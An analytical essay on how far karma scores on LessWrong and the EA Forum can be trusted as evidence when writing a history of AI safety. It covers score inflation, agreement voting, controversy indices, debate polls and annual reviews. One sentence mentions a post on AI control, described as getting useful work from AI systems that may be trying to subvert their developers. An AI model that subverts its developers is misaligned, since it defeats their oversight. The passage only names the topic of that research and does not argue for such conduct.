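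Ten years later, on 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The reply is a good comparison for Karnofsky's critique because in both, a well-known person disagreed publicly and in detail with Yudkowsky's side of the debate.

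Karma scores from different years are not a reliable measure of which post readers liked more. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists Christiano's reply with 914 points. In May 2026 it listed Karnofsky's critique with 323, although the critique had once been the most popular article in LessWrong's history. Even a June 2022 post about lessons from software security has a higher score than the critique, with 362 points in GreaterWrong's list.

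But the two months were very different. In May 2012, GreaterWrong lists only four posts with more than 100 points. Karnofsky's is far ahead of the runner-up, which has 136, and the fiftieth post has 18. The site's lists for three stretches of June 2022, about ten days in total, contain 150 posts, 17 of them with more than 100 points. The mean is 42.5 and the median is about 20, so half of these posts would have made the top fifty in May 2012.

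Christiano's reply scored 21.5 times the June mean. Karnofsky's ratio depends on how many low-scoring posts appeared in May 2012. The top fifty posts that month have a mean of 46.4, and all the others have 18 points or fewer, so the mean for the whole month must be lower. Karnofsky's ratio is therefore above 7, probably well above. GreaterWrong lists five posts with 3 to 12 points from about two and a half hours on the morning of 11 May. If May had 100 posts outside the top fifty, averaging 8 points, its mean would be about 21 and Karnofsky's ratio 15.5. With 200 such posts, the ratio would be 20.6, nearly the same as Christiano's.

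So much of the threefold gap, and perhaps almost all of it, reflects the change in scores between 2012 and 2022. The June mean is also the baseline for *AGI Ruin*, which would need about 660 points to match Karnofsky's critique at a ratio of 15.5, or about 875 at 20.6. These figures are approximate because the 150 posts leave out the first nine days of June, including the day *AGI Ruin* appeared.

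Comparing each post's share of its month's karma gives a different result, with Karnofsky's critique clearly ahead of Christiano's reply. If the rest of June 2022 was like the ten days in the lists, that month's posts have about 18,000 points in total, and Christiano's reply has 5% of them. Karnofsky's critique has about 10% of the points for May 2012 if there were 100 further posts, and 8% if there were 200. This method only approximates the formula above, because it groups points by the month of the post rather than the month of the vote.

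The two results are compatible. Compared with a typical post of its month, Christiano's reply did at least as well as the critique, but it appeared alongside perhaps 400 other posts and so received a smaller share of readers' approval. The ratio is better for judging how unusual a post was, and the share for judging how far it dominated the site.

Neither calculation removes late votes. Karnofsky's critique had 316 points in a copy of GreaterWrong from May 2025 and rose to 323 over the following year, thirteen years after it appeared. A single strong vote from an experienced user could account for those 7 points. If it had gained points at that rate since weighted votes arrived in 2018, more than 50 of its 323 points would come from people voting on it as a historical document. The minor posts of May 2012 have probably gained very little since then, so late votes raise Karnofsky's ratio as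 well as his score.

If LessWrong ever converted the old votes, the change would matter less here. It would have raised the scores of nearly all posts from May 2012, so dividing Karnofsky's score by the mean would cancel most of the effect. The critique's rank as the most-upvoted article on the site is safer evidence than either number, because it compares the post with everything LessWrong had published up to then, under the rules and with the readers of the time.

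## Approval, agreement and divided votes

Karnofsky's 2012 critique, which argued against donating to an institute that LessWrong's founder had co-founded, became the most-upvoted article on the site. Its karma does not show whether it persuaded most of the people who upvoted it, or whether many of them still supported the institute but were glad that a serious critic had written down his objections.

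Taking a high score as a sign that readers accepted a claim assumes that people upvote what they believe. Some users do, but others have described voting quite differently.

### What people mean by an upvote

An upvote can mean "I want more of this", "I think this is true" or "other people should read this". LessWrong asks users to vote for what they want to see more of. In the thread under *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a commenter called steve2152 described following a similar rule on the EA Forum. They generally downvoted a post only if they thought nobody should have written it, and often upvoted posts they disagreed with.

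Other people vote according to whether they think the author is right. Reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, asked users whether they wanted separate votes for approval and agreement. Khorton was in favour, and was tired of getting downvotes for useful information that happened to support an unpopular argument. Patricio could not see how such information would be useful, or why anyone would like a contribution they disagreed with. Konstantin Pilz could imagine upvoting a critical post so that more people would read it, while rejecting its conclusion.

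Some voters mix these judgements. One LessWrong user voted roughly according to how glad they were that a comment existed, multiplied by how much they agreed with it. They thought this best reflected how strongly they wanted to recommend the comment to others.

The forums' own guidance does not settle what a karma vote means. When Phadke, Hasselblad and Clifford (2023), in *Feedback requested*, asked EA Forum users about adding emoji reactions, EdoArad pointed out that the label on the karma button mentioned only how much a voter liked the item. Phadke, who worked on the forum, called karma "a bit of a catch-all" and was mostly content with that, because the site needed to combine many kinds of positive and negative feeling into one number, even if people voted for different reasons.

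The EA Forum's voting guidelines allow several of these reasons. According to a summary that a moderator posted on the forum's *Polls* page in 2025, users may upvote something because it is useful, because they want others to see it, or because they "just generally like it". They should not strong upvote something merely because they agree with it and want their opinion to appear first. Under the same guidelines, a relevant error is a good reason to downvote, and many factual errors justify a strong downvote. People who reject an argument usually think it contains an error, so the guidelines allow disagreement to lower a score more readily than agreement can raise it.

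It is unclear how many voters know these guidelines. The moderators posted the summary with a poll on that question, because they worried that people who vote but rarely write might be less familiar with the norms.

A post's instructions sometimes give upvotes a special meaning. Tremlett (2026), in *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*, listed ten possible debate topics as comments and promised to choose the one with the most karma at 9 a.m. on 2 February. An upvote there meant that someone wanted to debate a statement, whether or not they agreed with it. Anyone who collected those comments later without reading the instructions could mistake the winning statement for the forum's most popular belief.

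### How comments got a second score

LessWrong began experimenting with extra kinds of votes in January 2022. In *Open Thread* (2022), users could vote on a comment's overall quality and also on whether it was true or false, clear or muddled, on target or beside the point, and seeking truth or seeking conflict. They could also add icons for empathy, surprise, scepticism and enthusiasm. Only the overall vote affected the commenter's karma. The designer wanted users to learn from the ballot what made a good comment, even if they seldom voted.

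Many of the testers found the system overwhelming. Several thought the categories overlapped too much, since a true comment is usually also on target. One tester expected to write worse comments if they had to worry about making each one look true, clear and truth-seeking. Others liked it, particularly as a source of feedback for newcomers, who often get few votes and no replies.

The LessWrong team settled on two kinds of vote and tried this simpler system on more than fifteen threads. On 24 June 2022 the team turned it on for all new comment threads. The karma vote stayed on the left of each comment, and a vote to agree or disagree appeared on the right.

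A reader could now upvote a comment and also vote to disagree with it, for example if it argued carefully for a conclusion they thought false. They could also downvote a comment and vote to agree with it, if it was true but trivial, irrelevant or unkind. Each of the two votes could be strongly positive, positive, absent, negative or strongly negative, giving 25 combinations. A member of the team felt more comfortable upvoting good comments they disagreed with under this system, because nobody would take the upvote as a claim that the comment was true.

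The agreement score, like karma, is a net total. At launch, agreement votes had the same weights as karma votes, and one comment soon had an agreement score of −10 from a single strong vote. The author's automatic upvote affects only karma, though authors can also vote to agree with their own comments. A new comment therefore starts with some karma and an agreement score of zero.

GreaterWrong shows the same votes as the number of people who agreed and the number who disagreed, for example 10:1, and gives the weighted total when a reader hovers over the figures. This makes it much easier to see whether a score of 19 came from a broad consensus or from a few users with strong votes.

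The day after LessWrong launched the system, Reinstein proposed it for the EA Forum. JP Addison of the forum's team was surprised by how popular the proposal was, noting that the post had 80 karma. Reinstein jokingly asked whether users liked the idea or had just loved "my epistemic rigor and rhetorical clarity". His post was about this ambiguity, which its karma score could not resolve.

The EA Forum team first planned to let authors opt in to agreement voting, but testing went slowly and the results on LessWrong were encouraging, so in September 2022 they enabled it on all new comment threads. In August 2023 they merged agreement votes into a new set of reactions and removed the strong agree and strong disagree options. A high agreement score on an EA Forum comment from late 2022 may therefore come from a few strong votes, while a comment from 2024 needed more voters to reach the same score.

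### Few agreement scores for posts

The most important limit for a historian is that the second vote originally covered only comments. Posts, which contain most of the arguments people later cite, still had one score, as did the millions of words of discussion from before June 2022.

One reason Phadke gave for leaving out posts was that a post often makes many points, which makes it hard to agree or disagree with the whole. Isaac Dunn replied that many posts consist of several arguments for one conclusion, and a reader who rejects the conclusion can reasonably be said to disagree with the post. Dunn also suspected that, without a way to register disagreement, people downvoted instead. Another commenter, Jason, thought people did this too often and wanted a separate disagree reaction for posts.

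The EA Forum seems to have changed this a few months later. In *Forum update*, Hasselblad and Etherington (2023) announced reactions on posts and wrote that "agree/disagree reactions" were anonymous there, as they were on comments. Their wording implies that readers have been able to agree or disagree with an EA Forum post since October 2023. Older posts could collect these reactions only from people who came back to them, so a lack of agreement reactions on a 2019 post is not evidence of how it was received.

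LessWrong seems to have offered agreement votes only on comments, so neither *AGI Ruin* nor Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, which has 914 points, has an agreement score. Anyone who wants to know whether readers agreed with either post has to look at the comment threads.

### Objections to the second vote

Some critics doubted that people could separate approval from agreement. In the thread under Reinstein's proposal, Guy Raveh argued that people are biased and political, and that a second score would hide this without removing it. Rob Bensinger replied that just asking two questions would prompt some people to think about them separately. He added that users with unpopular views might vote more generously after receiving upvotes from people who disagreed with them. He thought even a superficial change would be worth making if it improved discussions by 8%.

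When the EA Forum launched the system, one user wrote that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something but wanting more people to see it. Another replied that they disagreed with the comment but thought it deserved an upvote for its contribution. The first user enjoyed the irony but still expected their own two votes to match in the vast majority of cases.

Raveh's prediction was at least partly right. A LessWrong developer later judged that agreement voting had helped a little but had not managed to separate out groupthink. People still gave strong upvotes to things they felt a tribal pull towards. Another user admitted to including agreement in the karma vote because LessWrong called it the "overall" vote, which they took to mean that it should include everything. Karma scores since 2022 are therefore probably a somewhat cleaner record of approval than earlier ones, but they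 still partly reflect agreement and tribal loyalty.

The voting rules also give users a reason to keep mixing approval with agreement. An agreement vote gives the author no karma and does not move a comment up the page, so a user who wants to reward people on their own side, or make a view more prominent, has to use the karma vote.

Others thought agreement should affect the ranking. If a thread asks a factual question, for instance, readers want the correct answer at the top. A defender of the new system accepted this, but expected people to upvote correct answers in such threads anyway. In open-ended discussions, the defender wanted to reward surprising arguments and good reasoning, because ranking comments by agreement would only list the audience's existing beliefs. Bensinger's idea of prompting separate judgements depends on keeping those beliefs out of the karma score. As a compromise,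 one user suggested letting each post's author choose how much agreement counted.

The word "agree" caused a longer argument. During the January trial, some users disliked voting "false" on an honest statement of someone's feelings and preferred "disagree". Another user insisted that truth obviously had to do with a comment's quality and agreement did not. After the launch, a user who had wanted a vote on truth said that negative agreement scores made them feel like an outsider and that they expected the scores to drive them away from the site, though ordinary downvotes did not bother them in the same way. A defender replied that they already took "agree" to mean that a comment was true as far as they could tell.

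For many statements, disagreeing is the same as thinking the statement false, but one commenter gave an exception. Suppose someone writes "I see a parrot". A reader who sees no parrot cannot truthfully say the same, and in that sense disagrees, but the statement is false only if the writer doesn't see one. Comments about personal experience, preferences and degrees of confidence all raise this problem. An agreement score of −8 on "I find this argument convincing" probably means that other readers did not find it convincing, since few of them would accuse the writer of lying.

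Many comments also contain several claims, and a single agreement score doesn't show which of them readers disagreed with. In late 2022 an EA Forum user asked about a comment that called climate change far from neglected and suggested that the movement try to interest Jeff Bezos in other causes. The comment had 9 karma from 11 votes and an agreement score of 2 from 7 votes. The user was puzzled that anyone would disagree with what seemed like a truism among effective altruists, but readers could have accepted the point about climate change and still disliked the plan to influence Bezos. On LessWrong, someone tried to solve this problem by posting each claim from a comment as a separate reply for people to vote on.

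One LessWrong user valued the old voting system because the only way to express disagreement clearly was to write a comment, which forced them to work out exactly what they disagreed with. They feared that clicking a button would satisfy the urge to respond. If they were right, threads since 2022 may contain fewer written objections for the same amount of disagreement.

### Do karma and agreement rise together?

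Users on both sites expected karma and agreement scores to be closely related. One LessWrong user offered to bet on it, predicting that karma would follow agreement except in a few cases, such as excellent arguments for unpopular views and true but banal remarks. Patricio expected to cast matching karma and agreement votes more than 95% of the time.

At the end of 2022, an EA Forum user plotted karma and agreement scores against each other for that year's comments and described the relationship as strong. Nobody appears to have published a correlation coefficient for either forum. A strong correlation could have several explanations. People may overrate comments they agree with, or they may tend both to agree with true comments and to find them useful, which would raise both scores without any bias. One commenter thought the main cause was that some comments have many more readers.

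Differences in readership could by themselves produce a strong correlation between karma and agreement scores. Suppose that on every comment, 80% of karma votes are upvotes and 70% of agreement votes are positive, with each vote worth one point. If ten people cast both votes, a comment gets 6 karma and an agreement score of 4. If a hundred do, it gets 60 and 40. Across comments with different numbers of voters, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, even though readers liked and agreed with each comment as much as any other.

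A programmer could test this with public data by collecting the karma score, the agreement score and the number of votes behind each for every comment since June 2022. They would remove the author's automatic upvote, discard comments with fewer than about ten votes of either kind, and divide each remaining score by its own vote count. The correlation between the resulting averages would no longer depend directly on how many people voted. Calculating it separately for each thread would keep a few heated arguments from dominating the result. For the EA Forum, the programmer would also need to analyze comments from before and after August 2023 separately, because strong agreement votes changed then, and check for the neutral votes that inflated vote counts until 2025.

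This would show whether readers as a group approve of the comments they agree with. It could not show whether bias was responsible, because the forums do not reveal who cast each vote. A correlation could also arise if one group of readers cast mainly karma votes and another group with similar tastes cast mainly agreement votes.

Comments with high karma and strong disagreement are especially informative. One EA Forum user asked for a way to find them, reasoning that since karma usually follows agreement, such comments must have received karma for another reason, perhaps because they gave readers an argument they had not considered. The user had found two comments of this kind very helpful but still disagreed with them. A comment with 50 karma and an agreement score of −20 is good evidence that readers took an unpopular argument seriously.

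### Votes that cancel out

Karma and agreement scores can both hide divided opinion, because opposing votes cancel out. The vote count does not always reveal the division, since votes differ in weight.

A post with 40 points from 30 votes could have twenty upvotes worth 1 point each and ten worth 2. It could also have ten strong upvotes worth 4 points each, ten normal upvotes worth 1 and ten downvotes worth 1. Readers could not tell from the page that a third of the voters in the second case disliked the post.

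A truth score of zero can mean that votes cancelled out or that nobody voted. One tester in the *Open Thread* asked LessWrong to keep displaying the score when it returned to zero, so that readers could distinguish the two cases.

FJehn, the EA Forum user who compared average karma across months in 2021, also tried to measure how divided voters were. The method came from Reddit's code. If U is the number of upvotes, D the number of downvotes, S the smaller of the two and L the larger, then

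controversy = (U + D)^(S / L)

The index can be no higher than the total number of votes, and the ratio of the smaller side to the larger determines how close it gets to that maximum. If the sides are equal, the exponent is 1 and the index equals the number of votes. If one side is much smaller than the other, the exponent is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. For a post with 50 upvotes, the index works out as follows.

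| Downvotes | Calculation | Controversy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | set to 0 by the code | 0 |
| 1 | 51^0.02 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 52^0.04 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 60^0.2 | 2.27 |
| 25 | 75^0.5 | 8.66 |
| 50 | 100^1 | 100 |

The jump at the top of the table comes from Reddit's code, which assigns 0 to a post without downvotes. The formula alone would give 1, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1. With this override, the first downvote raises the index by 1.08 and the second by only 0.09.

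On the EA Forum, the average index had several peaks in 2016 and 2018, then fell continuously until the data ended in March 2021. Kit, a commenter on the analysis, noticed that the average was often below 1, which could happen only if many posts had no downvotes. The graph might therefore have mainly shown how many posts got at least one downvote. FJehn recalculated the averages without the posts that had no downvotes and found a similar trend, so a change in the share of such posts does not seem to explain the decline.

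The forum's growth might explain some of the decline, though. A post with two upvotes and two downvotes has an index of 4, while a post with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes has an index of only 2.27, despite having five times as many opponents. Small groups of voters can also easily split almost evenly by chance. If later posts attracted many more upvotes but only a few more downvotes, the average index would fall even though no fewer people objected to each post.

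Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, individuals or the community's norms, although FJehn had expected them to be on familiar partisan topics. steve2152's voting habits suggest a reason. If most people downvote only what they think should not have been written, the index measures disagreement about whether a post belongs on the forum. A post making a strongly disputed claim about AI could then get only upvotes from people on both sides and have an index of 0.

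Another commenter, tamgent, suggested that the EA Forum ask a random sample of voters why they voted as they did. That would be the most direct way to find out what karma measures.

For comments posted since June 2022, the numbers of agree and disagree votes are a better basis for the index. A comment with ten agree votes and one disagree vote would score 11^0.1, or about 1.3. With eight disagree votes instead, it would score 18^0.8, or about 10. This would measure disputes over claims much more closely, although it would still be hard to tell which claim voters had in mind when a comment contained several.

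### Polls on a stated claim

To get around that last problem, Reinstein originally proposed that the author of a post would specify its central claim and readers would vote on that. The EA Forum's debate polls, which started in July 2024, do something similar. The forum displays a statement at the top of its front page, and users place a marker on a line between full disagreement and full agreement.

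The October 2024 statement was that an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. On a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), the 564 votes averaged 0.70. The 146 people who also left a comment averaged 0.72, so on this question the commenters' views were, on average, close to those of all voters.

The forum published every voter's position and username. At least 92 people, about 16% of the total, placed themselves below one third, and 19 of them disagreed completely. Karma scores don't provide this information, because a widely liked essay in favour of animal welfare could have reached 200 points that week whether the forum's users were nearly unanimous, evenly split or mostly opposed.

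Clear debate statements are hard to write. The July 2024 debate was about whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority for effective altruism, and several users found the reference to priorities confusing. In October, the organiser asked about a sum of money, partly to make the disagreement more precise. Even then, two people at 0.8 might have had different ideas about how the $100 million would be spent.

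Authors can now run such polls themselves. The forum added the feature to posts in time for EA Forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025), when one user polled the others on whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. Tremlett (2025) reported in *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature* that polls were surprisingly good at producing comments, because the site asks each voter to explain their choice. Tremlett added that these comments show the strength of the author's vote and whether the author has changed their mind since first voting. Some comments are blank, and a user who noticed many of them guessed that people thought their vote would not count unless they clicked the comment button.

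The forum later added polls to comments too, but one user still ran a poll with agreement votes. They posted three comments, one each saying that protests for a pause in AI development had had a positive, negligible or negative effect, and asked people to agree with one. When each comment contains a single claim, an agreement score is nearly as clear as a poll result.

The polls are recent, and they cover only the questions someone thought to ask and the people who chose to answer. They also don't show what anyone thought of a particular essay, since a user can take a position without having read any of the posts in the debate.

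## Popularity at the time and value in hindsight

Anyone who uses karma to choose posts for a history of AI safety assumes that the posts readers liked in 2019 were also the ones that proved useful. LessWrong and the EA Forum have both asked users to look back at old posts and vote on them again. A historian can therefore compare a post's popularity at the time with a later judgement of it, although many of the same people voted both times.

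### How LessWrong reviews a year of posts

LessWrong's first annual review covered the posts of 2018. The site's team thought readers paid too much attention to whatever was popular at the moment. It also believed people upvoted some posts because everyone agreed they were true and important, and others because they were exciting guesses, so a high score did not show which reason applied.

The review of 2024 began in December 2025, so voters had almost two years of hindsight on posts from January 2024 and about one year on posts from late December. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the team's announcement of that review, describes three phases. Users first cast preliminary votes for posts they consider important intellectual contributions. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, when anyone can review them. Posts with at least one review then enter the final vote.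 Only users who created their accounts before the year under review can vote, according to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*.

Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of strength 4 uses 10 and a vote of strength 9 uses 45. These figures fit the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n, so each extra unit of strength takes one more point than the unit before. With 500 points, a voter can support fifty posts at strength 4, for a total strength of 200, or eleven posts at strength 9, for a total of 99. In the first review, which allowed stronger votes, one person used 465 points on a single vote of −30. This method is called quadratic voting because the number of points a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength.

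Users can strongly upvote every post they like, but a reviewer who rates one post extremely important has less of their voting budget left for the others. The review is therefore better suited than karma to ranking good posts against each other. It isn't fully independent of karma, though, because since the review of 2023 the site has multiplied each review vote by the voter's strong vote power, which grows with their karma.

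*2018 Review* reports only 59 voters in the first review, and *2019 Review* reports 88 in the second. The table adds later figures from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

| Year of the posts | Posts written | Nominated | In the final vote | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 1,500 | 75 | 75 | 59 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 333 |
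| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

For 2023 and 2024, the fourth column leaves out posts with zero or negative vote totals. In each of the last three rows, only about 3% or 4% of the year's posts reached the final vote, so the great majority have no later judgement to compare with their karma.

### The EA Forum's Decade Review

The EA Forum held one large review in the winter of 2021–22, covering the first ten years of effective altruism. Users sorted posts into seven categories, from "super strong downvote" to "super strong upvote". As on LessWrong, a post needed at least one written review to reach the final round, where voters could adjust their choices using quadratic voting. The forum then awarded $12,500 in prizes for the winning posts and the best reviews.

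The main difference between the two reviews is the period they cover. LessWrong compares posts from the same year, which have had similar amounts of time to influence people. The Decade Review put posts that were many years old on the same ballot as posts that were a few months old. The older posts had had more time to prove useful, but voters probably remembered the recent ones better.

The EA Forum has also asked users at the end of the year which posts they found most valuable. Few people took part in these surveys. They are also a weaker test of karma because the page that collected the answers listed posts by upvotes and karma, and the forum's staff warned that this order could have affected the answers.

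### Karma and votes in the first LessWrong review

After the 2018 review, a commenter calculated the correlation between each post's karma and its review total, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without "Affordance Widths", a post that many people apparently voted down because of its author. Karma thus accounted for about 13% of the variation in review totals, or 18% without that post. Another commenter found a slightly stronger correlation, 0.46, between karma and each post's place in the final ranking.

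The relation seemed fairly steady up to about 150 karma and weaker above that. The commenter who noticed this suspected that very popular posts had attracted votes simply because they were popular. A member of LessWrong's team suggested another cause, that until June 2018 users could vote only at full strength. The weakening may also mean very little, because few posts scored above 150 and a trend is easy to miss in so few points.

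The correlation of 0.355 is probably too low, for two reasons. First, the 75 posts were selected from about 1,500, and people rarely nominate posts that nobody liked. If most of the others were both unpopular and unimportant, including them would strengthen the correlation. Second, the review totals were imprecise. A typical post got votes from 17 people, and the organisers estimated that moderate votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places.

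Another feature probably makes the figure too high. A member of the team pointed out that people tend to vote for posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read the popular ones. Suppose two posts are equally good and everyone who has read either gives it a vote of strength 4. If 40 voters have read the first and 10 have read the second, the first gets 160 and the second 40. Karma would then appear to predict value when it had only predicted readership. Averaging the votes over each post's readers would fix this, but the ballots don't show who had read what. About 71% of the possible votes in 2018 were neutral, and a neutral vote could mean that the voter had read the post and found it unremarkable or had never opened it.

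### Two comparisons on the EA Forum

About six months after the Decade Review, EA Forum user Nathan Young made a similar comparison in *Karma Police*. Young took the review's top 150 posts and looked up each one's rank by inflation-adjusted karma. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, which Young called a passing grade.

The 0.47 figure depends heavily on how Young handled missing posts. The karma list stopped at 371, and over half of the 150 posts were not on it, so Young gave each of them a rank of 1000. This treated the 372nd post and the 3,000th alike, and placed both far below the 371st. If exactly half the posts were missing and the rest were spread evenly over the list, about 97% of the variation in karma rank would come from whether a post was on the list. So the 0.47 mainly shows that posts near the top of the Decade Review were more likely to be among the forum's 371 highest-ranked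 posts than posts near the bottom of the 150. It is very little evidence of whether the 10th post by karma was better than the 100th.

Young's method also could not detect popular posts that later looked worthless. Young started from the winners of the review and checked whether they had high karma, so a post that ranked fifth by karma but got no support in the review would not be in the data.

Young doubted that the Decade Review had identified the most valuable work in effective altruism. Voters had a lot of posts to get through, and influential books and podcasts were missing from the results. Young also thought the review undervalued posts that had been extremely useful to a small group, a problem it shares with karma.

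Another EA Forum user compared karma with Nuño Sempere's estimates of research value. Sempere, who researches how to estimate the value of projects, had assessed early winners of the EA Forum Prize in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit for comparing different kinds of research. The user took the middle of Sempere's range for each post and found a correlation of 0.4 with karma, with a p-value of 0.3. If karma and value were unrelated, a sample this small would produce a correlation at least as strong about 30% of the time.

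The sample was eight posts. In some copies it appears as 82 because a footnote number has run into the figure, but a correlation of 0.4 across 82 posts would have a p-value far below 0.001. With eight posts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.86. All eight had won a prize, so the comparison included no ordinary posts.

The user also wanted to know whether a post with twice the karma was twice as valuable. Straight lines and curves fitted the eight posts about equally well, so the data couldn't show whether it was. The best-fitting curve implied that a particularly valuable paper would get 475 karma. The user thought it was worth closer to 10,000, which no post could realistically get from a forum of that size.

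### The reviews held since 2024

Nobody appears to have published the same correlations for LessWrong's recent reviews, but the results can be compared with lists of the most popular posts. Of the 50 posts from 2023 with the most karma, as listed on GreaterWrong in June 2026, 26 finished in the top 50 of the review of that year's posts, 10 finished lower and 14 do not appear in the published ranking.

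Karma did well by this test. More than half of the 50 posts with the most karma became winners in the review, compared with about 0.4% of the rest (24 of roughly 6,200). Nine of the review's top ten posts were among those 50.

Karma was much less useful for ranking the popular posts against each other. For the 36 posts on both lists, the correlation between karma rank and review rank is about 0.34, close to the figure for 2018. The post that won the review described AI control, an approach to getting useful work from AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their developers. It is not on the karma list, so it had 281 points or fewer. An essay on whether intelligence or starting material matters more in chess had 325 points and finished 199th in the review.

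The results for 2024 matched karma less closely. LessWrong describes 49 of the 50 winners on its page for that year, and 19 of them are among the 50 posts with the most karma in GreaterWrong's list. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the first-placed post and five others in the top 50. The highest-scoring of the six had 337 points, so at least 24 posts from 2024 had more karma than the first-placed post.

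The gap was widest among the most popular posts. Eight of the ten most popular posts of 2023 finished in the review's top 50, but only three of the ten from 2024 are among the 49 winners. The three posts with the most karma in 2024 were a fundraising appeal for LessWrong, a music album the site released on April Fools' Day, and a collection of emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Nobody reviewed any of them, so none could enter the final vote. The four most popular posts of 2022 in GreaterWrong's list, including *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply, did all receive reviews. With so few years to compare, it may just be that jokes and appeals happened to be popular in 2024.

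The overlap in both years may also be somewhat too high, because the karma figures date from after the reviews. Writing a review brings an old post back to the front page, where it can get more upvotes from people who like it. A fair test would use the scores from just before nominations opened.

### Popular posts that fade

Some users think they can tell in advance which popular posts will do poorly in the review. When a LessWrong post reaches 100 karma, an automated account opens a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, on whether it will finish in the review's top 50. Every market starts at 14%, because 364 posts from 2024 had reached 100 karma and about 50 would win. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* recommended betting against many of these posts without reading them closely.

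The bets were against fundraisers, jokes, community surveys, project announcements and obituaries. For example, an upvote on the announcement of a scientist's death may express condolences, and two years later nobody has a reason to nominate the post. The essay named LessWrong's fundraising appeal as a post that people loved but would not reread, and the appeal did not reach the final vote. If the kind of post is enough to predict failure, much of the gap between karma and the review exists because readers were rewarding something different when they first voted, not because of random error.

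But the review doesn't show that the missing posts were wrong. "The Waluigi Effect", a theory that training a chatbot to have a trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite trait, had 643 points, the second-highest score of 2023, but no reviews. Readers might have decided the theory was false, lost interest in it, or assumed somebody else would write the review.

A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* proposed an "anti-review" to look for posts that had many upvotes but turned out to be false or badly confused. A defender of the existing review replied that one could already find popular posts that people no longer endorsed by comparing the highest karma scores with the review results. That comparison would produce a list of candidates, but someone would still have to work out which were mistaken and which were only out of date.

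The rules also discourage critical reviews, because reviewing a post that has no reviews makes it eligible for the final vote, which a critic may not want. One user suggested that reviews marked as critical should not count towards eligibility. Under the current rules, a popular post that nobody defends can drop out without anyone explaining what was wrong with it, and its karma does not change.

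### Links from later posts

People can vote for a post in a review without having used it. A link from a later post is more direct evidence of use, because the person who wrote the later post had some reason to send readers to the earlier one. In its instructions, LessWrong asks reviewers to say more than that a post is great. Its example of a good review comes from someone who has linked the post to about seven people and can say what it helped them understand. Such reviews can also record links that people sent in private messages, which the forums' databases don't include.

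Nobody seems to have compared karma, review results and link counts for the same set of posts. The forums' public data would allow it, but raw link counts would be misleading. Older posts have had more time to collect links, so the count should cover the same period for each post, such as its first three years. It should also count each linking author only once and exclude the post's own author. For example, several of Carlsmith's winning essays from 2024 belong to one series, so links among them would be Carlsmith linking to his own work.

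Even with these corrections, link counts measure influence rather than usefulness, because a post that later writers cite as a mistake can have as many links as one they build on. A low count is also hard to interpret for a technical post, because the people who used it may have cited it in a research paper instead of on the forum.

Links can also raise karma, as they may have done for the 2015 EA Forum post that rose from about 10 points to 59. Comparing that post's current score with its number of links would make karma look like a good predictor of influence, even though most of the karma came after the links. Testing whether early popularity predicts later use requires the score from a post's first few weeks.

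### Why community news outscores research

All ten of the EA Forum posts with the most karma in 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, but community posts received less than a third of the karma users gave that year. Judging the forum by its top ten posts would therefore exaggerate how much its users cared about the community relative to other subjects.

Two members of CEA's online team attributed this to how many people feel able to vote on a post. The forum's readers have different specialities, but nearly all of them belong to the community. Suppose the forum has 1,000 readers, with 250 each in animal welfare, global health, biosecurity and AI. If 60% of the animal welfare readers upvote an excellent study of fish farming, it gets 150 votes. If 20% of all readers upvote a post about the movement's conferences, it gets 200 votes, even though a smaller share of its audience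 upvoted it.

Posts that need no special knowledge have the same advantage. The team compared a complaint about the forum's font, on which everyone can have an opinion, with a careful argument that the font is bad for people with dyslexia, which readers would need to check against several studies. The complaint would probably get more attention. High karma then keeps a post on the front page longer, so more people can vote on it. The team worried that authors would notice which posts earned the most karma and drift away from research.

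Some users thought that karma was working as it should. They argued that general readers can use a high score to find posts that are interesting and easy to follow, and that most readers cannot judge a specialised study anyway. One defender argued that popular posts were seldom bad, while many good posts had low scores because they were technical or because few people had seen them. The LessWrong results support the second claim fairly well, since 24 of the review's top 50 posts from 2023 were outside the karma top 50. They are less helpful on the first, because a popular post that nobody nominates two years later, such as a successful fundraising appeal, was not necessarily bad.

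Other replies questioned whether research deserved more karma. One user asked what entitled the team to decide which posts were important. Another pointed out that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, ranked building effective altruism third on its list of the world's most pressing problems. A third argued that researchers in fields such as development economics would get better feedback elsewhere, which left the forum free to concentrate on questions the whole community shared. On this view, the top ten for 2022 accurately records what readers wanted to discuss in a year when the movement was dealing with the collapse of FTX. The founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had been one of the movement's largest donors.

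However, votes may not even reflect what voters themselves read. One user admitted to reading mostly community posts, because they took less energy, but giving nearly all their upvotes to technical posts to encourage people to read them. This user's votes therefore understated how much attention they gave to community posts.

Some of what makes a post popular can also make it more valuable. One EA Forum user listed accessible writing among the reasons karma was a poor guide to impact. Another objected that accessible posts usually have more impact too, because more people can act on them. The second user still thought accessibility raised karma more than it raised impact.

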